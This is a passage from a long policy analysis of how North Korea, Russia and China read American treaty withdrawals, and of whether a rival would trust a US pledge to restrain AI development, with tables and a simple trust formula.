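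A better test came in Hanoi in February 2019, when Kim and Trump discussed an actual exchange. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex. His foreign minister said afterwards that Kim had wanted relief in return from the parts of five UN sanctions resolutions, passed in 2016 and 2017, that affected civilian trade. Trump said Kim had in effect asked for an end to all the sanctions while keeping nuclear sites outside Yongbyon. Reuters later reported that Trump had handed Kim a written request to transfer his nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States, which was close to what Bolton had meant by the Libya model.

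The talks therefore failed over how much each side would give and in what order. The sticking point does not seem to have been whether a later president would keep the bargain, as it often was for Iran in Vienna. Distrust may still have shaped the North Korean offer. Kim wanted to give up one site and keep his weapons, and he asked for relief from UN sanctions, which Washington could not have restored alone because Russia or China could veto a new resolution. But these sanctions also hurt North Korea the most, so he had reason to seek relief from them whatever he thought of American promises.

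### After the attacks on Iran

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on the use of its nuclear weapons, and Kim told parliament he would no longer bargain over them. The law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces. That provision guards against an enemy who tries to kill the leadership, as happened to Gaddafi, and has little to do with broken agreements.

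North Korea's response was fairly restrained when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *Spokesperson for Foreign Ministry of DPRK Strongly Denounces U.S. Military Attack*, published by the state news agency KCNA, condemned the violation of Iran's sovereignty but drew no lesson about nuclear weapons. After the second war began in February 2026, North Korea's foreign ministry accused the attackers of choosing war behind a pretense of peace, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This is closer to a complaint about American good faith, since Iran had been negotiating when it was attacked.

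Kim himself drew the lesson about nuclear weapons that March. Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, quotes him telling parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" North Korea had been right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk". His wording resembles the statement on Libya fifteen years earlier. WTOP News' *Kim Jong Un utiliza la guerra con Irán para justificar la decisión* (2026) reports that he did not name Iran, and that he had said he would meet Trump again if Washington accepted North Korea as a nuclear power and dropped its "hostile policy".

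On 14 June North Korea's foreign ministry called denuclearization an "irreversibly finalised matter" and cited American arms sales to South Korea and Japan as a justification, according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum three days later. Within a week of the signing, Kim said that exercising his country's position as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026).

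### Cause, confirmation or excuse?

The order of events rules out the simplest claim, that Libya and Iran made North Korea want the bomb.

| Date | North Korean step | What Pyongyang had already seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2003 | Announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Collapse of the Agreed Framework; American preparations to invade Iraq |
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Invasion of Iraq; Libya disarmed and rewarded |
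| May 2009 | Second nuclear test | No attack on Libya yet |
| February 2013 | Third nuclear test | Gaddafi overthrown and killed |
| 2017 | Sixth test and first intercontinental missiles | The United States still in the JCPOA |
| September 2022 | Law on using nuclear weapons | American exit from the JCPOA |

According to a 2011 analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, North Korea had rejected the idea of a Libya model before its first nuclear test. Libya's disarmament still looked like a success at the time. In September 2005, North Korea signed a statement promising to give up its weapons in return for security assurances and other benefits, but the Atlantic Council judges that it promptly shunned the deal. North Korea blamed American financial sanctions imposed at about the same time.

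Libya more plausibly reinforced a decision North Korea had already made. In 2012, within months of Gaddafi's death, North Korea wrote its nuclear status into its constitution. But Kim had just succeeded his father and had his own reasons to look strong. Earlier that year, his government had also agreed to suspend nuclear tests in return for American food aid, though the deal soon collapsed over a rocket launch. If Libya had convinced North Korea that every bargain with Washington was a trap, Kim would have had little reason to make that deal or the offer in Hanoi.

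North Korea's official statements fit justification of an earlier choice at least as well as they fit learning from Libya. After the 2013 test, KCNA said the fate of countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes proved North Korea "very far-sighted", according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*. This presents Libya as proof that North Korea had already chosen correctly. Castelli similarly argues in *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* that the great powers' uneven commitment to arms control has reinforced the case potential proliferators already made for deterrence. Without access to North Korean records, outsiders can't tell how much Kim believes the argument and how much he finds it useful.

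The JCPOA exit is the least likely cause of the refusal. By the time Trump left the deal, North Korea had built its bombs and, according to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), had a credible intercontinental missile. The exit probably did more harm by removing a possible counterexample. If the United States had stayed in, its diplomats could have pointed Kim to an adversary that had accepted strict nuclear limits and was still receiving sanctions relief from a president who disliked the deal.

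## How do Russia and China use the record, and how good is their own?

Russian and Chinese officials cite the American exits more often than North Korean officials do. The complaint is useful to both governments whether or not they believe it, because they compete with the United States for influence over other countries and Washington accuses them both of breaking agreements. They use it to justify new weapons, deflect accusations, appeal to other countries and bargain.

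### Justifying new weapons

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin told parliament that Russia was building new strategic weapons in response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed, according to the annotated transcript in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. The weapons included a heavy intercontinental missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, an air-launched hypersonic missile called Kinzhal, and a manoeuvring glider called Avangard. Putin warned that if Russia did nothing, American defences would eventually make its nuclear arsenal worthless.

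In 2018, American missile defences were a long way from being able to stop Russia's nuclear arsenal. The United States had 44 long-range interceptors, while the 2010 New START treaty let Russia deploy 1,550 long-range warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* judged that the defences could not stop an arsenal of that size, but noted Moscow's worry about its ability to strike back after an American attack. If an American first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the 1,550 warheads, for example, Russia would have about 78 left, and 44 perfect interceptors could stop more than half of them. Real interceptors are far from perfect, but no treaty has limited their number since 2002, so a Russian planner has some reason to worry about the future.

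The American exit was probably not the only reason for the weapons. Putin said that Russia first tested the glider in 2004, so its designers had probably started work before the United States left the treaty in 2002. Kinzhal's stated range of just over 2,000 km is too short to reach the United States, though it could hit the American defence sites in Romania and Poland. Putin also faced an election 17 days after the speech. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* argues that he was mainly addressing Russian voters, and that he could offer them little improvement in their lives.

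### Deflecting accusations

After Putin met Joe Biden in Geneva on 16 June 2021, a BBC reporter asked him about the Western belief that Russian policy is unpredictable. Putin replied that it was the United States that had acted unpredictably, by leaving the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, according to Rev's *Vladimir Putin Press Conference Transcript After Meeting With Biden in Geneva* (2021). But in 2001 he had said the ABM exit came as no surprise, and nine days before the Geneva meeting he had signed a law taking Russia out of Open Skies. Moscow blamed that decision on the American exit, saying the remaining members would not promise to keep images of Russia from Washington.

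China has responded to criticism in a similar way. Asked in April 2025 about a new American report on countries' compliance with arms control agreements, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the United States the biggest disruptor of the arms control system and told it to examine its own actions, according to China Daily's *Beijing* (2025). When an American diplomat criticized China's arms control policy at the UN in 2020, a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua (2020) called the accusations baseless and described Washington as the gravest threat to strategic stability.

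### Appealing to other countries

Russian and Chinese officials choose different exits to complain about.

| Statement | American exits named |
| --- | --- |
| Putin, March 2018 | ABM Treaty |
| Putin, June 2019 | ABM and INF treaties |
| Putin, June 2021 | ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties |
| Chinese foreign ministry, November 2020 | Open Skies Treaty |
| Chinese foreign ministry, February 2023 | INF and Open Skies treaties, Paris climate agreement, UNESCO, UN Human Rights Council |
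| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | None by name |

In these remarks, including his 2019 comments to news agencies, reported by TASS, Putin named only treaties whose loss affected the military balance with Russia. He left out the JCPOA, although Russia took part in it. The Chinese foreign ministry's 2023 list includes climate, culture and human rights, which matter to many countries with no stake in arms treaties. The list is part of a long attack on American power, reprinted by Consortium News as *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023). It includes the American exit from the Paris agreement but not Biden's return to it in 2021. Another Chinese text, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, counts 17 organizations and treaties that the United States has left since the 1980s, and it does include the JCPOA.

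In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). In it, China blames "a certain country" for undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements, and presents itself as a defender of the UN and of developing countries. China also objects to the ground-based intermediate-range missiles that the same unnamed country has deployed in the Asia-Pacific. The INF Treaty would have kept such American missiles out of the region while leaving China free to build its own.

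Trump's second term gave China more chances to present itself this way. When he began withdrawing from the World Health Organization in January 2025, Beijing said the organization's role should be strengthened. In May, it pledged $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, while the United States had recently contributed more than $600 million a year. China gained some goodwill at a modest price, but it has not replaced the United States as a funder.

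### Bargaining

Putin said in the 2018 speech that Russia had spoken openly about its weapons plans since 2004 to encourage other governments to negotiate. He said nobody had listened, "so listen now". He claimed that Washington had rejected every Russian proposal on missile defence. RFE/RL's annotations include a different account from the American ambassador, who said in 2016 that Russia had walked out of talks on the subject and refused confidence-building measures.

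A government that can show that Washington wrecked past agreements can more easily argue that Washington should concede first in the next one. When China's foreign ministry criticized the Open Skies exit as improper for a major country, it also urged the United States to accommodate Russia's concerns, according to China Daily (2020). In the 2025 white paper, China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions". Those countries are the United States and Russia, so the demand would not affect China's own forces for many years.

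### Russia's own record

Russia's worst breach was of the promises it made to Ukraine in return for Ukraine's nuclear disarmament. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

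Russian leaders have offered two defences. In March 2014 Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Sergei Lavrov, his foreign minister, later said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. By Putin's argument, a government could drop its promises whenever its partner had a revolution. Lavrov's leaves out the promises about borders and force, which come before the nuclear one in the text. None of the four American exits is comparable, because Russia attacked a state that had given up nuclear weapons after receiving Russia's promises.

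New START is a more complicated case. The treaty limited deployed warheads and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Washington declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and on 21 February Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. It argued that Western support for Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances, and accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal note, covers both the US declaration and the Russian suspension.

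Russia suspended its participation in the treaty instead of withdrawing. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but said nothing about suspension, and Washington called the suspension legally invalid. Suspending let Russia keep American inspectors out while the United States remained bound by the treaty's limits, which a withdrawal would have ended for both countries. Washington responded by withholding its own data.

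On 2 November 2023 Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Five days later Russia left the treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe, and the United States and its NATO allies then suspended their own participation, according to the Chinese journal Contemporary World (2024). Moscow said, correctly, that withdrawing ratification of the test ban only matched the position of the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Russia announced both withdrawals openly, as the United States had announced its own. But Russia's overall record is worse because it also includes the invasion of Ukraine and, if Washington and its allies are right, years of secret cheating on the INF Treaty.

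### China's own record

China says in its white paper that it has ratified or signed more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties and strictly complies with them. The total includes the test ban treaty, which China, like the United States, has signed but never ratified. None of these treaties limits how many nuclear weapons China may have, so China has never had to decide whether to stay in an agreement like New START.

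China's best-known breach is of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it ratified in 1996. In a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal set up under the convention ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The convention makes such rulings binding, but China called this one null and void. It argued that the dispute was about sovereignty over islands, which the convention doesn't cover, and that in 2006 it had opted out of compulsory arbitration over sea boundaries. The tribunal had considered these objections and found that it had jurisdiction over most of the case, a question the convention leaves to the tribunal. The United States is poorly placed to criticize China over this because it has never joined the convention.

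In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The pledge limited the use of a technology that both countries had and that is hard to monitor. Security firms reported less Chinese hacking of American companies, although the decline had started before the promise. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its word, and prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

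The wording of the 2015 pledge makes a breach hard to prove. It left both governments free to spy on each other, and even theft from a company violated it only if the purpose was commercial. *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2023), a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, accuses China of aggressive cyberespionage against governments and many private organizations. The pledge may have allowed some of this activity. China's foreign ministry responds to such accusations by calling the United States an "empire of hackers".

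China has also long refused to join the United States and Russia in negotiating nuclear limits. *Evaluating Current Arms Control Proposals* (2024), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reports that China was adding missiles while rebuffing American requests to discuss strategic stability. China responds that its arsenal is much smaller, which was still true in 2024, when it had about 600 warheads and the United States had about 3,700. But by the Pentagon's estimates, China's total had roughly tripled since 2020.

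China does not break a promise by refusing to accept arms limits, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges it to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. But its refusal has helped to end agreements whose loss it now regrets, because the United States cited China's freedom to build missiles when it left the INF Treaty.

In its white paper, China says that it exercises "utmost restraint" in the size of its arsenal. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, identifies the document as China's first statement on nuclear policy since its rapid build-up became public. China gives no warhead count with this claim of restraint, and argues that openness about intentions matters most. Its main evidence of good intentions is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is also a pledge of restraint, which nobody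 can verify by inspection and a Chinese leader could revoke in a day. China is therefore asking other countries for the kind of trust that it says the United States has forfeited.

### Do they believe their own argument?

Russia can be right about the ABM Treaty despite its own conduct in Ukraine. But if Moscow really thought American promises were worthless, it would have stopped asking for them. In 2020 it offered to extend New START for at least a year without conditions, and Washington refused. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in early 2021, and Putin thanked Biden for the extension in the same Geneva answer in which he listed the American exits.

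In December 2021, when Russia was demanding legally binding guarantees against NATO's expansion, Putin said that even those could not be fully trusted because the United States easily left treaties that no longer interested it, but that they were better than verbal assurances. The remark suggests that he distrusts American treaties but still sees some value in them. It is weak evidence of his views, because he made it in public while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, and he may have wanted the talks to fail.

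In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer required little trust because it was short, did not restore inspections, and left each side free to add warheads if the other did. It also suited Russia, because the United States had many warheads in storage that it could put back on its missiles. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", as Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) translates it. He was apparently referring to those stored warheads.

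Washington did not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant explains that the United States did not want to limit its arsenal while China expanded its own. For the first time since the 1970s, the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, no unspoken understanding about them and no talks on a new agreement.

Russia kept asking for arms control talks. On 28 September Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 20 October he called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" but insisted that future talks take British and French nuclear weapons into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. Russia risked little by calling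 for talks, because Washington wanted China included and China refused. Still, the calls are hard to reconcile with a belief that American treaty commitments are worthless.

China has also kept making agreements with Washington. It signed a trade deal with Trump in January 2020, after he had pulled the United States out of the JCPOA and the INF Treaty, then bought far less from the United States than it had promised. In late 2025 the two countries agreed to a one-year truce in their trade war, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The truce was short, and if the United States broke it, China could again restrict exports of the rare earth metals that American industry needs. A government would choose such terms if it distrusted Washington or if it merely expected its own interests to change.

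On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The meeting is little evidence of whether Russia and China trust American promises, since none of the three leaders gave anything up.

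What officials say is better evidence when they are not addressing foreigners. A Chinese scholarly article, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats 1972 to 2002 as the era of arms control by treaty and dates its end to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. This suggests that Chinese specialists regard the withdrawal as a turning point and don't mention it only to criticize the United States abroad. But the article is about the history of arms control, and Chinese scholars write under censorship. Internal assessments of how long the United States would keep a proposed promise would be much stronger evidence.

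China does not appear to hold Russia to the standard it applies to the United States. China's white paper does not mention Russia's withdrawals in its survey of threats to arms control, and Contemporary World reports them without blaming Moscow. This suggests that China objects mainly to American power and its effects on Chinese security, and less to states leaving treaties.

The most useful test of each government's sincerity is what it would give up for protection against an American exit. Iran showed some sincerity in Vienna by spending months negotiating over protections such as stored centrifuges and wind-down periods. If Russia accepted lower limits on its own forces in return for a US law requiring Congress to approve any withdrawal, or China gave up something valuable for a longer notice period, that would be good evidence that they fear another exit. If they showed no interest in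 such safeguards and asked only for better terms, their complaint about US withdrawals would look more like a bargaining tactic.

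## How far would a rival discount an American pledge to restrain AI?

An agreement to restrain AI would have to include China, and by late 2026 Washington had promised Beijing very little about AI. Two of its commitments would impose limits if kept, but both concern the use of weapons, and neither limits how capable an AI system may become. With hardly any AI promises to go by, a rival would have to judge whether Washington would keep a limit on capability from other evidence, including the treaties the United States has left.

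### The promises that exist

The best-known American reversal on AI is poor evidence about whether Washington keeps agreements, because it broke no promise to a foreign government. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The order did not stop any company from building anything. It was an instruction from a president to his own government, so the next president could always cancel it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation does show how quickly American AI policy can change.

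In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment with no inspections. Neither side gave up much, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. They also could not check each other's compliance, because governments keep the details of their nuclear command systems among their most closely guarded secrets.

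The next promises came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

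The US government broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational in mid-November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Public statements also did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a working channel would only carry warnings, and it could lapse in the kind of crisis it is meant for. China suspended talks on military safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

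Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it contains no commitments to foreign governments.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts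 to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The broad version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but an army could satisfy the narrow one by having an officer order the operation, whatever its machines did afterwards. The difference matters because the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

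| Promise | Form | Status in late 2026 | What it restrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Presidential order to US agencies | Revoked in January 2025 | Nothing; it required developers to report |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | No means of checking it | Machine control over nuclear use |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Political commitment | Next exchange due in November | Nothing |
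| Incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Not operational in mid-November | Nothing; it would carry warnings |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary accord with six companies | Signed; unenforceable | Company procedures |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Oral, as described by one side | No monitoring announced | At least the launching of major operations without a human |

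Trump gave Beijing mixed signals about whether he would go further. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's call for human control. But after the summit he said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted moderate safety regulations.

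### Who thinks the treaty record matters?

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that Washington and Beijing should try to limit AI as the superpowers had limited their most dangerous weapons in the nuclear age. They offered arms control as an encouraging precedent, but the US withdrawals weaken it because they ended some of the agreements the superpowers had reached.

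Other writers see monitoring, rather than American credibility, as the main obstacle. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the monitoring that would expose cheating also exposes military secrets. If they are right, many AI agreements will fail before anybody asks whether the next president would keep them. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in his 2023 study of nuclear verification. He concluded that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties had been, but only after a lot of preparation, including finding ways to inspect chips without revealing what their owners want to keep private.

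In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely even less on promises. They expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. A government that can carry out such a threat must have good intelligence about its rival's data centres and has little need for the rival's promises. But sabotage is a hostile act between nuclear powers, and a government might reasonably prefer a doubtful promise.

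Chinese scholars who commented on the Shenzhen summit gave reasons closer to Daryl Press's theory that present interests determine credibility. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the meeting "will not alter the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more positive. Soon after the Republicans did badly in the midterm elections, he took Trump's friendly words as a sign that domestic change had not altered the president's approach to China, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That reassurance does not extend to Trump's successor.

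Neither scholar was discussing a proposed limit on AI, and Wu was speaking to a state newspaper during a friendly summit. Their remarks don't show whether China would bring up the treaty exits once it had something to lose. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected a more confrontational period after the new Congress took office in January, with Democrats pushing for tighter controls on chip exports. If he is right about the mood in Beijing, Chinese officials already allow for changes in American politics when they deal with Washington on technology.

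### How AI differs from missiles and uranium

A missile has to be flight-tested before its owner can rely on it, and other governments can track the tests. Inspectors can weigh uranium. Training a leading AI model takes many specialized chips, usually in data centres that draw as much power as a town, so a government can find the buildings by satellite. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one training a forbidden model. The finished model is a file that can be copied, and better methods can improve it without new buildings.

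The United States would also find it easier to resume AI work than to rebuild a banned weapon. When it left the INF Treaty, it was still more than a year from having new missiles, and Iran took about two months to exceed the JCPOA's stockpile limit. A company that had paused a training run but kept its chips, data and staff could restart within days. A ban on new data centres would take longer to reverse, because companies would first have to build them.

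The value of a few months' lead is the hardest thing to estimate. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after Shenzhen. If he is right, a government that honoured a pause while its rival secretly carried on might never recover. If followers can copy each advance within months, the same mistake would do limited harm. Nobody has shown which view is correct, but American officials publicly favour the first. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and called continued progress at its leading laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He had explained on television why a president might abandon an AI pledge, so a Chinese official could see the motive without going back to the ABM Treaty.

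Private companies complicate the promise further. Arms manufacturers built intermediate-range missiles only for governments, so Reagan could give them up by cancelling orders. AI companies build their models with private money and sell them to the public. A president who promised restraint would have to stop them, which would probably require a new law and might lead to lawsuits. The companies and their investors would also have a large stake in ending the pledge from the day he made it. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

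An American government would find it harder to hide a violation in a commercial laboratory than in a military one, because company employees change jobs, talk to reporters and sometimes complain in public. China's government has much tighter control over what its companies and newspapers disclose. An American president might therefore have more reason to worry about secret Chinese violations than Xi would about American ones.

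China would also consider how restraint would affect its position, and it might reject a mutual pause even if it trusted Washington completely. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. A pause under those conditions could leave China in second place with little chance to catch up.

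### How much trust is enough?

A rival does not need to be certain that the United States will keep a pledge. The trust it needs depends on what it would gain if both sides held back and what it would lose if it held back alone. Let *G* be the gain and *L* the loss, both compared with having no agreement, and let *r* be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that the United States will keep its word. The agreement is worth *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L* to the rival, so it should accept when

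*r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With illustrative values of *G* = 1 and *L* = 3, the rival needs *r* to be above 0.75. If early detection lets the rival resume its own work before it has fallen far behind, cutting *L* to 0.5, *r* only needs to be above 0.33.

In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, one American exit from an agreement that the other side had respected raised the estimated chance of another from 0.22 to 0.37. Trust in the next pledge would therefore fall from 0.78 to 0.63. By the same formula, with a loss of 3, the agreement's value would fall from 0.12, which is barely worth accepting, to −0.48, and the rival would refuse it. With a loss of 0.5, the value would fall by about a third, from 0.67 to about 0.45, and the rival would still sign.

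A pledge's length matters in the same way. Under the earlier invented figures for changes of party, an agreement has a 0.7 chance of surviving one election and a 0.34 chance of surviving three. A rival that would lose 3 from a broken promise would reject a pledge that has to survive even one election, while a rival that would lose 0.5 could just about accept one that has to survive three.

The gain is uncertain too. If China expected a pause to preserve the American lead, and so valued mutual restraint at only 0.5, it would need *r* to be above 0.86 with a loss of 3. Washington could lower that threshold by easing its chip controls, but that would help the rival it wants to stay ahead of.

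The formula is too simple because it treats every broken promise alike. The United States announced all four of its exits. If it left an AI pledge in the same way, a rival that had kept its chips and staff could resume work that week and would lose little. A secret violation could go unnoticed for a year and would be much closer to the case where *L* is 3. The exits of 2002 to 2020 are direct evidence only about open withdrawal, the less harmful kind of failure. An open exit can still put the rival at a disadvantage if the departing state prepares for it. While a pledge limited training, American companies could lawfully buy more chips and build more data centres, then use them all once the president had given notice. Russia made a similar complaint about the warheads that the United States kept in storage under New START.

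### Would the usual remedies work?

Governments have several ways to protect an agreement against a change of mind. The table gives rough guesses at how each would have affected the four American exits if everything else had stayed the same.

| Remedy | ABM Treaty | JCPOA | INF Treaty | Open Skies Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law requiring Congress to approve withdrawal | Possibly prevented | Possibly prevented, but Congress would not have passed the law | Withdrawal possibly prevented, suspension unchanged | Possibly prevented, though a weaker law failed |
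| Ratified treaty | Unchanged; it was one | Delayed by a notice period, but the Senate would have refused | Unchanged; it was one | Unchanged; it was one |
| Two years' notice | Delayed to December 2003 | Delayed to May 2020 | Delayed to February 2021, suspension unchanged | Delayed to May 2022 |
| Allied co-signature | Probably unchanged | Unchanged; allies took part | Perhaps delayed | Unchanged; allies were members |
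| Simultaneous or staged steps | Unchanged | Unchanged, at less cost to Iran | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Short renewable terms | Refusal to renew instead of exit | Refusal to renew, perhaps sooner | Refusal to renew instead of exit | Refusal to renew instead of exit |

A law requiring congressional approval for withdrawal, like the one Congress passed for NATO, would have given opponents of each exit a real chance to block it. Democrats controlled the Senate when Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty, and the House when Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties. Republicans held both chambers in May 2018, but their 51 senators were short of the 60 needed to end debate on a bill approving the JCPOA exit. But such a law would not have stopped Trump from suspending the INF Treaty over Russia's breach, and he ignored the weaker rule Congress had made for Open Skies.

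A statute could add more credibility to an AI pledge than to a missile treaty, because a president would probably need one to stop private companies from training a model. Like the laws that carry out some trade agreements, the statute could stay in force after the president left the agreement. He could still refuse to enforce it. He could also use any waiver it contained, so a rival should look for a law without one.

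It is uncertain whether Congress would pass a law restraining AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but she was one of 435 members, and Trump could have vetoed such a bill.

The United States withdrew from the three arms treaties even though it had ratified them. Ratifying an AI pledge as a treaty would still show a rival that both parties supported it, but getting 67 Senate votes might take years, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

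The length of notice mattered most for Open Skies, which the United States left two months before Biden became president. If the treaty had required nine months' notice instead of six, he could have revoked the notice without Senate approval. A two-year notice period under the INF Treaty would have ended on 2 February 2021, thirteen days after his inauguration. Biden might have let both exits proceed, since he later declined to rejoin Open Skies, but staying in would have been legally much easier than rejoining.

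For AI, the notice period for withdrawal needs to be at least as long as the rival would take to restart its own programme. Anything longer mainly allows time for an election or a negotiation before the withdrawal takes effect. A longer period is also harder to obey for a president who thinks his country is losing a decisive race. He can obey a two-year notice period for a missile that his engineers have not built yet, but if a company could train the forbidden model in a few months, he would be tempted to break the agreement before the period ended, and the rival would need a way to detect that.

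Allies could not keep the United States in the JCPOA, but they delayed its suspension of the INF Treaty by 60 days. They might have won more time if they had also signed that treaty, though they had little to threaten Washington with in any of the four cases.

Other governments have somewhat more leverage in AI, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch and Japanese machinery and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. These suppliers could in principle promise to stop deliveries to any country that left an agreement. It is hard to imagine them doing this to the United States, which several of them depend on for defence. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Beijing would probably see the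 supplier governments as part of the American side and place little value on their guarantee.

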